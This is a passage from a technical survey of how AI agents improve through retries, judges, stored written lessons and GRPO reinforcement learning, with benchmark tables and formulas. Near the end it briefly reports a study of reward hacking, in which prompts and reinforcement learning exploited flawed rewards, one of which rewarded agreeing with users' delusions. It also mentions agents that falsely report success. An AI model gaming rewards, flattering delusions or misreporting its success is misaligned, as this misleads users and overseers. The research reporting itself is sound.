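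For each programming problem, the agent wrote up to six unit tests, ran its program against them and reflected if the program failed. It did not see the results of the benchmark's own tests, which were used only to score the final program. The table compares Reflexion with a single attempt by GPT-4. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems, and the Rust version of HumanEval contains only the 50 hardest.

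| Benchmark | Single attempt | Reflexion | Wrong programs among those that passed their own tests | Right programs among those that failed their own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |

Reflexion's three-point drop on MBPP Python more likely came from self-written tests that failed correct programs than from tests that passed wrong ones. Of the programs that failed, 59% were correct, so the agent was often revising working code. Shinn and colleagues blame the wrong passes, but these can't be the whole explanation. The agent would have submitted the same wrong programs without Reflexion, so passing them misses a chance to improve the score but doesn't lower it. The Rust version of MBPP had about the same share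 of wrong passes and still gained 4.5 points. Chance differences between runs could also explain part of the drop.

Shinn and colleagues removed the tests and the reflections in turn on the 50 Rust problems to separate their effects. GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt. With reflection but no tests it solved 52%, apparently because it couldn't tell when a program was finished and kept editing good ones. With tests but no reflection it stayed at 60%, and with both it reached 68%. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. Still, the drop without tests fits the earlier results on revision without labels.

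Reflexion did not improve performance in two other experiments. On WebShop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds of 100 shopping requests because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't helpful. They think the task requires more varied exploration than the agent managed, since a shop's search engine handles ambiguous queries badly. With StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, accuracy on HumanEval was 26% both with and without Reflexion.

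### Replacing the benchmark's verdict with a judge

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, tested whether a judge could run this loop without an answer key. Their judges received the instruction, the agent's actions and usually just the final screenshot. Some judges processed the screenshot directly, while in others a vision model described it and a language model used the description to reach a verdict. Pan and colleagues hid the instruction from the vision model because it otherwise tended to report things that the task called for but that weren't on the screen.

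The table shows how often each judge agreed with WebArena's own tests, and with people who reviewed attempts at 120 Android tasks.

| Judge | WebArena | Android |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, looking at the screenshot | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen-VL-chat, looking at the screenshot | 68.0% | 70.2% |
| Description, then Mixtral | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| Description, then GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |

The WebArena figures are less impressive than they look because the agent under review succeeded on only 15.6% of tasks in Pan and colleagues' run. A judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have been right about 84% of the time. Pan and colleagues also examined 30 wrong verdicts from each judge. They traced about half of the GPT-4-based judges' errors to faulty reasoning and about 30% to ambiguous tasks or success criteria. Misread or poorly described screenshots accounted for 5% to 10%.

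Pan and colleagues then gave the GPT-4 web agent up to three rounds of Reflexion, with a judge deciding whether it should reflect and retry. The success rate rose from 15.6% of tasks to roughly 18% with the Mixtral judge and 20% with GPT-4V, relative gains of 16% and 29%. They also ran the loop with WebArena's own tests as the judge, which they treat as the upper limit for a better judge. They didn't run a version that retried without reflecting, so the gain may come largely from the extra attempts.

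In a preliminary study, Pan and colleagues found that false negatives did more damage than false positives. A false positive ends the loop with the failed attempt unchanged, while a false negative makes the agent redo a task it had already completed. The new attempt nearly always failed, which seems plausible because the model has to invent a mistake to reflect on and then avoid what worked.

Shinn and colleagues took the opposite view for programming, preferring false negatives to false positives because the agent might recognize that the test was wrong and keep its program. The two positions are compatible because a program remains available while the agent reviews the failed test, whereas a web agent loses its finished work when the environment resets.

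False negatives have specific causes that a builder can sometimes remove. *RMSWeb* (2026) reviews successful web attempts that a screenshot-based judge had marked as failures. In about 42% of them, the proof of success was in the page's underlying structure, which the agent could read but the judge couldn't. In about 21%, the judge reasoned incorrectly, for example by inventing a requirement. In the rest, the judge overlooked screenshots or later page states that showed the task was done.

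Checkers make the same kind of error. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 checker defects found while building and auditing a suite of software tasks. Of these, 24 were false negatives and two were false positives. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

Pan and colleagues also used a judge to choose training data, a method called filtered behaviour cloning. An agent attempts many tasks, the judge marks which steps made progress, and the agent learns to imitate only those. On iPhone, they collected 737 attempts by the agent CogAgent at 80 training tasks. The original agent solved 8 of 52 test tasks. Training on all its own steps raised this to 11, and training on the filtered steps raised it to 14. A larger Android experiment used another agent, Auto-UI, with 560 training tasks and 96 test tasks. The original agent solved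 15, and training raised this to an average over three runs of 18.9 without the filter and 26.0 with it. The Android result is better evidence that the judge helped, because a difference of three iPhone tasks could easily be chance. In filtering, a false negative only discards a good example, so it does much less harm than in a retry.

### What an imperfect verdict costs

The earlier formula for recovery and harm assumed that the agent revises every answer. With a judge, the agent retries only after a "fail". Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent solves at first. It retries a failed attempt unless the judge gives a false positive, and it redoes a successful one only after a false negative. For one retry, then:

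gain = (1 − p) × (1 − false-positive rate) × recovery rate − p × false-negative rate × harm rate

Suppose the agent solves half of its tasks, the judge marks 20% of failures as successes, a retry fixes 30% of the failures the judge catches, and redoing a successful task spoils it 90% of the time. Retrying failures adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 12 percentage points, to the success rate. If the judge marks 10% of successes as failures, redoing them loses 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5 points, for a net gain of 7.5. If it marks 30% of successes as failures, the loss is 13.5 points and the agent ends up 1.5 points worse than without retries. The break-even false-negative rate is about 27%.

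These numbers are calculated from assumed rates, and no experiment has confirmed them, but they show why the same judge can help a weak agent and harm a strong one. The table varies only the initial success rate. The 16% rate is close to that of Pan and colleagues' web agent, and 86% is Claude Fable 5's score on OSWorld-Verified.

| Initial success rate | Change with 10% false negatives | Change with 30% false negatives |
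|---|---|---|
| 16% | +18.7 points | +15.8 points |
| 50% | +7.5 points | −1.5 points |
| 86% | −4.4 points | −19.9 points |

A 30% recovery rate is optimistic for hard tasks. Pan and colleagues' agent gained only about 4.5 points in three rounds, far less than the table's first row. For strong agents, the false-negative rate matters more. With the Universal Verifier's error rates (1% false positives and 32% false negatives), the formula gives a gain of less than half a point at 50% initial success. The verifier's strictness is useful for measuring an agent, but harmful when each "fail" discards finished work.

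### Does reflection beat a fresh attempt?

As with revising an answer, the fair test is to compare reflection with the same number of fresh attempts.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) applied this method to programming in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* The model wrote several programs, ran the tests, explained each failure and wrote a repair. GPT-4 did best with many initial programs and few repairs of each. On 300 problems from the APPS benchmark, ten initial programs with one repair each had 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 programs written without repair. With two initial programs and ten repairs each, the pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 programs without repair. Weaker models sometimes gained nothing from repair.

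Poor explanations seem to have been part of the problem. When programmers explained the failures of 40 programs, GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% when it used its own explanations. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. The programmers expressed uncertainty in seven explanations, while GPT-4 expressed none.

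Plain retries also cost less. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) reports that GPT-4 with plain retries solved 92.0% of HumanEval for $2.51. A debugging agent that started from Reflexion's programs solved 92.9% for $7.26, but the difference in accuracy is within the variation between runs. LATS, which searches over many possible attempts, solved 88.0% for $134.50.

In the clearest breakdown, *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave three small coding models up to eight retries on each of 378 problems from a harder version of MBPP, stopping when a program passed the benchmark's tests. Some retries started from scratch. In others, the model saw its failed program with only a notice that it was wrong, with the test output, or with the test output and an instruction to diagnose the failure first. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

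| Model size (parameters) | Fresh attempt | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Test output and written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Fresh attempts scored higher than written diagnosis for the two smaller models and about the same for the largest. Showing a model the test output made no measurable difference compared with telling it only that it had failed. Written diagnosis used 5.5 times as many output tokens as fresh attempts for the smallest model and 2.5 times as many for the largest. Many earlier papers compared their results with a single attempt. By that comparison, the test output would seem to have raised the smallest model's score by 12.2 points.

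Verma attributes the losses to anchoring. A model that saw its failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Anchoring hurts less as models improve, because a better model's failed program is a better starting point, so the result may not apply to current frontier models.

Reasoning models show a hint of the same effect. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, independent answers combined by majority vote did better than a sequence of revisions. Within a sequence, asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to refine its answer.

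#### Feedback that names the defect

In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on twelve recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model had to write a program that solves an optimisation problem by a prescribed method, which splits the problem into a master problem and smaller parts. Software tested the solution, and a judge read the code to check that it used the method. After a failure, the model either started afresh or revised the program after writing a diagnosis based on its code, the output and the judge's reasons.

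The first attempts succeeded in 853 of 972 cases. Of the 119 failures, one retry with reflection fixed 94 and one fresh attempt fixed 67. With up to ten attempts in total, retries with reflection fixed 117 and fresh attempts fixed 110. Reflection is therefore most useful when an attempt uses a lot of resources or the agent gets only one more.

How well reflection works also depends on the feedback the model receives. When the judge had rejected the method and explained why, the next reflection attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases, but when the model was told only that its solution wasn't good enough, reflection repaired 25 of 64 failures. The fresh attempts never received the judge's explanation, so much of reflection's lead over them probably comes from that information.

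Most of reflection's lead comes from Claude Sonnet 5 and the rule that a solution labelled "optimal" without proof counts as a failure. Sonnet 5 often made this mistake, including in all ten fresh attempts at one problem. If those programs counted as successes, reflection's lead after one retry would fall from 27 cases to eight. The models also saw their previous program along with the diagnosis, and Cheng and colleagues didn't test the two separately.

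There is even less reason to expect a gain when the model also writes the feedback itself. Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026) had a small model list the datasets mentioned in 50 research papers (*Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*). With the same retry limit, it produced 165 records with rule-based feedback alone and 168 with model-written reflections added. They ran each version once and had no answer key, so the three extra records may not even be correct.

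#### Six attempts on web tasks

The most direct test on agents is in *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, September 2026), which gave small, recent models up to six attempts at tasks in WebShop and MiniWoB, the collection that MiniWoB++ extends. All methods shared the first attempt. Plain retry then started over with no record of earlier failures, while Reflexion added its reflections. The table, which also includes the paper's own method, VEX², shows the percentage of tasks solved within six attempts.

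| Benchmark and model | Plain retry | Reflexion | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 93.9 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 | 61.0 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 | 56.0 |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 | 58.0 |

Reflexion did better than plain retry with two of the models and worse with the third. Its 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is well beyond chance, so Reflexion's original failure on that benchmark doesn't hold for every model. Two newer memory methods, which Bai and colleagues adapted from learning across tasks, also helped in some settings and hurt in others.

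They then repeated the ALFWorld and HotpotQA experiments with GPT-4o-mini and varied how often the agent saw its reflections. On ALFWorld, the agent solved 76.1% of tasks when it always saw them, 74.6% when it never did, and 81.3% when a program hid them a quarter of the time. The higher score at the end of the run with some reflections hidden could be due to chance. On HotpotQA, the agent answered 49% of questions correctly when it always saw its reflections and 50% when it never did. Plain retries recovered 14 questions that the agent had failed at first, but recovered none in Shinn and colleagues' experiments.

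On ALFWorld, the agent that always saw its reflections and the agent that simply retried solved similar numbers of tasks, but not all the same ones. The agent with reflections solved 15 tasks that plain retry missed, and plain retry solved 13 that it missed. A reflection seems to help when it identifies the real problem and to waste the remaining attempts when it doesn't. Unlike the programs in Verma's experiment, reflections made the agent less likely to repeat a failed attempt exactly. When the program showed reflections on only some retries, the agent repeated a failed sequence of actions in 10.9% of ALFWorld retries with reflections and 37.6% of those without. Most of the changed sequences still failed.

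After each failure, VEX² has a language model list possible approaches and divide the remaining attempts among them, to avoid committing every attempt to one explanation. In one case, the agent had chosen the right shade of a cosmetic foundation but the purchase failed. The model assigned three of the five remaining attempts to a different product, two to rechecking the options and none to repeating the purchase. The next attempt succeeded. VEX² beat plain retry in all six settings, though both leads with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance. The experiment matched the number of attempts but not the number of model calls, so VEX² and Reflexion used more computation than plain retry.

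#### When more attempts stop helping

Fresh attempts need a reliable judge too. If an agent keeps trying until a judge accepts an attempt, the probability that the accepted attempt is correct is the share of the judge's acceptances that are correct, however many attempts the agent makes. In the earlier OSWorld calculation, that share was 23% for a judge that sees the final screenshot and an agent that succeeds one time in ten. Judges are often bad at catching agents that wrongly report success. On the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, none of the setups in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) separated true from false successes more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

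### Sharing reflections within a search

Reflexion starts over from the beginning even if the mistake came at the last step. Tang, Chen and Lan (2026), in *Agent Alpha*, describe an agent that can return to an earlier point and take a different path. Each state of the computer is a point in a tree, and each branch is an action. The agent repeatedly chooses a promising point, tries up to five different actions from it, and has a model compare the results and score them. To decide where to go next, it gives each action a priority:

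priority = best score found beyond the action + c × √(visits to all actions at that point / (visits to this action + 1))

The first part favours actions that led to good results, and the second favours actions the agent has rarely tried. The constant *c* sets the balance between them. After each pass, the model writes a reflection on the path it took and uses it to propose actions in the next pass. A lesson from one branch can therefore affect another without the agent redoing the steps that went well.

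Agent Alpha solved 64.3% of OSWorld tasks with GPT-5-mini. Agent S3, which makes three complete attempts and chooses the best, solved 54.3% with the same model. But Agent Alpha took an average of 1,117 seconds per successful task and Agent S3 took 313, so a fairer comparison would have given Agent S3 more attempts. Agent Alpha reached 77.3% with GPT-5.2, a leading score in February 2026 that other agents have since passed.

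Tang and colleagues didn't test the search without its reflections, so how much the reflections contributed is unknown. Changing other parts of the search lowered success, to 58.0% when the model scored each action separately instead of comparing them, and to 45.4% when the search used a path's average score instead of its best one. The average probably did worse because one good path is enough to finish the task, and bad neighbouring paths lower the average.

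### When the first attempt can't be undone

The agents in these experiments could retry because the environment could be reset to its starting state. Agent Alpha's search must also restore states from the middle of a task. A real inbox can't be restored in either way. If the email agent forwards the wrong message, a second attempt can send the right one, but Alice has already received the first. If the first attempt was correct but the judge wrongly marked it as a failure, she gets the message twice. Bai and colleagues leave irreversible actions as an open problem.

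The same trouble can arise within a single attempt, when a command takes effect but returns an unclear error. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), an agent that automatically retried such commands often carried them out twice. Checking first whether the action had already happened sharply reduced the duplicates. An agent that checked but never retried did about as well as one that checked and then retried if necessary, so most of the benefit came from the check. In the email errand, the agent should therefore check the sent folder before sending again, even when the judge's verdict is "fail".

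## Carrying written lessons to new tasks

A Reflexion agent uses its reflections only to retry the same task, although some would help on other tasks. After forwarding the wrong email, for example, the agent might note that it should compare dates when one person has sent several messages. That would also help with requests involving other people. Several methods save such lessons and supply them on tasks the agent hasn't attempted. Most published results are improvements, and some were achieved without true success labels. But a mistaken lesson can do more harm than a mistaken reflection, because it can affect many tasks instead of only a retry.

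### From attempts to lessons

The methods share a basic procedure:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks.
2. A checker, a judge or a comparison with the true answer labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A model reads the attempts and writes lessons that should apply more widely.
4. A program adds the lessons to a store, or a model merges them with the old ones.
5. On a new task, the agent's prompt includes either the whole store or the lessons that look most relevant.
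6. Some methods also test the lessons and discard those that don't help.

*METAREFLECTION* (Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues, 2024) is an early version that uses GPT-4. The agent attempts four training tasks at a time and reflects on those where its answer didn't match the true one. The model then combines these reflections with its existing instructions. In one case, the instructions already advised adding a person's profession to a search, and a new reflection suggested adding a film's release date. The model could keep both or replace them with a general rule about adding identifying details. A general rule covers more cases but may be too vague for a weaker model to apply. The system therefore tests the new instructions on the same four tasks and five others, and returns to the old ones if the new ones don't do better.

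On HotpotQA with a search tool, the instructions raised accuracy on 80 new questions from 19.6% to 35.0%. This probably overstates the benefit, because Gupta and colleagues chose only questions that the agent consistently failed but could answer correctly within three rounds of reflection. A better result comes from a test on security faults in cloud configuration files, where accuracy rose from 73.4% to 90.2%. One lesson was which setting in a file indicates that a resource is locked, the sort of detail GPT-4 was unlikely to know.

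### Lessons labelled by a judge

Using true answers to training tasks is legitimate, because the agent never sees the answers to the test tasks, but somebody has to supply the training answers. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a judge. Tasks arrive one at a time. Before each task, the program finds the most similar earlier task and adds its lessons to the prompt. Afterwards, the same model that did the task judges whether it succeeded and writes up to three lessons, using one prompt for successes and another for failures. The program stores these lessons and never removes any.

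In one WebArena task, the agent must find the date of the user's first purchase. Without lessons, it looked at the "Recent Orders" table and answered with a date from it. With a lesson from an earlier task, it opened the full order history and found the correct date.

The table shows the percentage of 684 WebArena tasks solved. Synapse saves whole attempts as examples, and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) saves routines from successful attempts.

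| Model | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

On SWE-bench Verified, lessons raised the success rate from 34.2% to 38.8% with Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Pro. Extra computation can't explain much of the gain. By Ouyang and colleagues' token counts, the whole system used only about 4% more tokens per task than the agent without memory, partly because the agent with lessons took fewer steps.

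It is less clear how widely the lessons apply. Many WebArena tasks use the same few websites, so a lesson about one shop's order history is likely to be useful again. The paper also claims that lessons transfer to tasks spanning several sites, but there are only 29 such tasks, and ReasoningBank solved only one or two more of them than the agent without memory. Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks, is a better test, with 912 tasks from unfamiliar domains. On these, Flash chose the correct action in 36.6% of steps with lessons and 31.9% without. It got every step right in only 1.6% of tasks with lessons and 1.0% without.

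The judge agreed with the true labels only 72.7% of the time on WebArena's shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality by flipping some of the true labels. Success rates were similar for judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, and highest with perfect labels. This makes sense if many lessons describe how a site works, since the order history is in the same place whether the attempt passed or failed. However, the simulated errors were random. A real judge may repeatedly approve the same kind of mistake, and the resulting lessons would then all be wrong in the same way.

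With Flash on the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%. AWM's success rate instead fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it included failed attempts, probably because it copied bad routines from them.

### When true labels matter

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, ran the same method with and without true labels. Their system, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of short numbered entries, such as how to use a particular function or which mistake to avoid. One model role attempts tasks and marks which entries were useful or misleading, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third proposes small additions. Ordinary code merges the additions into the playbook, counts the marks, and removes near-duplicates. ACE puts the playbook itself in the prompt, whereas ReasoningBank picks out one earlier experience.

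The table gives scores on new tasks after ACE had learned from a training set. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated applications such as email. In FiNER, a model assigns one of 139 labels to items in financial documents, and in Formula, it calculates financial quantities. The AppWorld scores are averages of several success measures, and the GPT-5.1 row covers only the easier of AppWorld's two test sets.

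| Benchmark and model | No playbook | Learned with true labels | Learned without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.1 | 54.2 | 60.2 | 61.3 |
| FiNER, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| FiNER, GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 81.0 | 78.2 |
| Formula, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| Formula, GPT-5.1 | 73.0 | 84.5 | 76.5 |

True labels made little difference on AppWorld, where the agent gets outside feedback even without them because it runs its code and sees whether it works. FiNER provides no such feedback. DeepSeek's gain on FiNER nearly disappeared without labels, and when it learned from the test questions as they arrived, its accuracy fell to 67.3%, below where it started. GPT-5.1 still gained without labels, so a stronger model may draw sound lessons from weaker evidence. On Formula, though, GPT-5.1 lost most of its gain without labels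 while DeepSeek kept most of its own, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

How the lessons were stored mattered at least as much as the labels. On the easier AppWorld test set, DeepSeek scored 53.3 without lessons and 70.3 with ACE's small edits, but only 56.9 when a model rewrote the entire playbook at each step. Zhang and colleagues observed what they call context collapse in an earlier method that rewrites everything. The stored lessons shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step, and accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% the agent reached without lessons.

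### GEPA and the comparison with reinforcement learning

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) checks every change it makes to a prompt, whereas ACE can add an entry without checking that it helps. GEPA starts with a simple prompt and runs the system on a small batch of training tasks. A model then reads the attempts, the scores and any text from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error messages, and rewrites the prompt. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch and discards it unless the average score goes up. It tests the prompts it keeps on a separate validation set and finally returns the one with the best average score on that set.

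A search that always revises the current best prompt tends to get stuck on one idea. GEPA therefore keeps any prompt that does best on at least one validation task, unless another prompt makes it redundant. It picks the next prompt to revise at random from these, favoring those that lead on more tasks. On four benchmarks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

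Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which uses scores to update the model's weights. Both used Qwen3 8B, a small 2025 model, and GRPO had 24,000 attempts on each benchmark. IFBench tests precise instruction-following, HoVer tests fact-checking across several articles, and PUPA tests whether a system can get help from another model without revealing private information. The other two new benchmarks test maths.

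| Benchmark | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six benchmarks, though its lead on LiveBench-Math was less than a point. Its large leads were on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the system has to search for documents. One HotpotQA prompt, written for another model (GPT-4.1 mini), included the lesson that if the first search finds the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the next search should name the region. A few sentences can convey a strategy like that, but they can't help as much with competition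 maths, and GRPO scored six points higher on AIME.

The paper's best-known figure, "up to 35 times fewer" attempts, comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 attempts GEPA took to find its best prompt. GRPO scored lower on IFBench after training than before, so the ratio compares GEPA with training that hadn't helped. By total budget, GEPA used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer attempts, which is still a big reduction.

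GEPA also received more detailed feedback than GRPO, which received only the scores, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of written lessons from the benefit of that extra detail. The results don't show that an agent can improve without success signals either, since GEPA uses scores at every stage. The tasks were mostly question answering, not operating a computer. On AppWorld, Zhang and colleagues found that GEPA raised DeepSeek's score from 42.4 to only 46.4, although they were testing it as a rival to ACE.

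*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, November 2026) compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on a larger Qwen model. It used three environments with deliberately flawed rewards, including one that rewarded agreeing with some users' delusions. In two of the three, no GEPA prompt fully matched reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model. This isn't a clean test of useful skills, because the scores partly measure how well each method exploited the flaws, and the models that wrote GEPA's prompts seemed to avoid suggesting exploits. Still, it fits the AIME result. GEPA learns a lot from a limited number of attempts, while reinforcement learning can sometimes go further with many more.

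### Why words might teach more than a verdict

The argument behind GEPA is that a pass or fail contains very little information. If an agent succeeds with probability *s*, the average information in a verdict, measured in bits, is:

H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

A success-or-failure signal carries at most one bit of information, when the two outcomes are equally likely. For an agent that succeeds one time in ten, it carries 0.47 bits on average. Suppose an agent failed at an email-forwarding task for one of eight equally likely reasons. If it learns only that it failed, it has to try the eight fixes one by one, and needs 4.5 attempts on average to find the right one. A note that Bob sent two messages and the agent forwarded the older one identifies the reason, which provides three bits.

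A written lesson has to be true. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) treats learning as ruling out hypotheses with each piece of feedback. It proves that the agent's choices become, on average, as good as the best available, provided that the feedback is unbiased, the agent can interpret it, and the hypotheses the agent is considering include a correct one.

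Model-written reflections often fail the first of these conditions, as many of GPT-4's explanations did in Olausson and colleagues' program-repair experiments. A false explanation can also do more damage than a false verdict, because it directs the agent towards a wrong fix and may rule out the right one. GEPA limits this damage by using scores to decide whether to keep the changes that reflections suggest. ReasoningBank has no such test, so it depends much more on the model's explanations being right.

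### How stored lessons go wrong

#### False lessons

Suppose a judge approves the attempt in which the agent forwarded Bob's older message. The agent might then store the lesson that the first message in a list is the one to forward. On the next such task, it follows the lesson, makes the same mistake, and may get the same approval. Nothing in this loop removes the lesson. Something similar probably caused DeepSeek's drop on FiNER without labels, though Zhang and colleagues didn't trace individual lessons.

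In one test on FiNER, a model deliberately added harmful lessons to the playbook. When it added one at every step, accuracy fell to 66.7%, four points below the agent with no lessons. When it added one every fifth step, accuracy was 76.1%, close to the 78.3% reached without harmful lessons. That is reassuring about occasional errors, but the 78.3% is the score for learning with true labels, which could correct the bad lessons. The test doesn't show that a playbook built without labels would recover.

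A false lesson shows up in the agent's records as the same error on different tasks whose prompts included that lesson. Builders can see this pattern only if they log which lessons each attempt received. ACE's counts of misleading entries are less useful than they could be because the model itself marks the entries as misleading.

#### Lessons that don't transfer

A lesson can be true of one task but not help with others. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) gave GEPA 200 attempts to improve a GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, mostly named lessons about individual tasks, and success on those tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. The researchers then added ten new tasks, on which the optimized agent succeeded in 7 of 20 runs, compared with 10 for the original. Across all 22 tasks, the optimized agent succeeded in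 24 of 44 runs, compared with 25 for the original.

A second round of GEPA on all 22 tasks brought the prompt to 195 lines and success to 72.7%, but left no unseen tasks to test it on. The samples are too small to show that GEPA made the agent worse at new tasks, and Wang and colleagues make a competing product. Still, the lack of any visible benefit on new tasks is a warning, since the prompt clearly contained details of the old ones.

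Prompts can overfit even when they are selected on a validation set. One variant of GEPA merges parts of different prompts, and the prompt it produced scored 28.2% on IFBench, compared with 36.9% for the original prompt. The original was among the candidates, so the merged prompt must have done at least as well on the validation tasks. Signs of overfitting are lower scores on new tasks than on old ones, and lessons that mention task names, file names or specific answers.

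Wang and colleagues' own method rejects any change that makes the agent fail a task it could already do. After learning from the first 12 tasks, their agent succeeded in 32 of the 44 runs. The rule is sensible, but it may not fully explain the result, because their method could also edit the agent's tools and code, while GEPA could edit only the prompt.

#### Crowded memory

Lessons can also interfere with each other as their number grows. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Flash solved 49.7% with lessons from the most similar earlier task, 46.0% with lessons from two, and 44.4% with lessons from four, all higher than the 39.0% it solved without lessons. A builder can find this problem by running the same tasks with different numbers of lessons.

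ACE gives its agent a long playbook and does well, which seems to contradict this. Zhang and colleagues argue that models can pick out the relevant parts of a long prompt. AppWorld tasks also share many functions, so more of the playbook is relevant to each one. The best length probably depends on the task. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), which lets an agent revise how it writes its lessons, ended up with 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. A long playbook also costs more to use. ACE's agent read about 366,000 tokens per AppWorld task, more than twice as many as the agent without a playbook, though in a test with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of ACE's input came from a cache, which made it much cheaper.

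## Training agents on success signals

Training changes the model's weights, so the agent can keep what it learned without a written lesson in its prompt. A common method since 2025 is to train a model first to imitate successful attempts and then with reinforcement learning, where the agent makes its own attempts and the verdict on each one determines how the weights change.

### How a verdict changes the weights

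In GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting state. The attempts differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. A checker or judge scores each one, and the method converts the score into an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

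Suppose the email agent makes eight attempts and forwards the right message in two of them. If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

An attempt is a long string of tokens that the model wrote, including its reasoning, clicks and typing. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens of a successful attempt become more probable in the situations where the model produced them, and the tokens of a failed attempt become less probable. The size of the push depends on the advantage. To stop one batch of attempts from changing the model too much, GRPO limits each token's contribution. In the version that Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, use for web agents, the contribution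 is:

min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

The ratio is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and clipping keeps it between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a token from a successful attempt stops contributing to weight updates once its probability has risen by 20%.

The table shows how the advantages depend on the number of successes.

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
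|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A success in a group of mostly failures is strongly reinforced. But if all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from those rewards. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time fails all eight attempts in 43% of groups, and one that succeeds 1% of the time does so in 92%.

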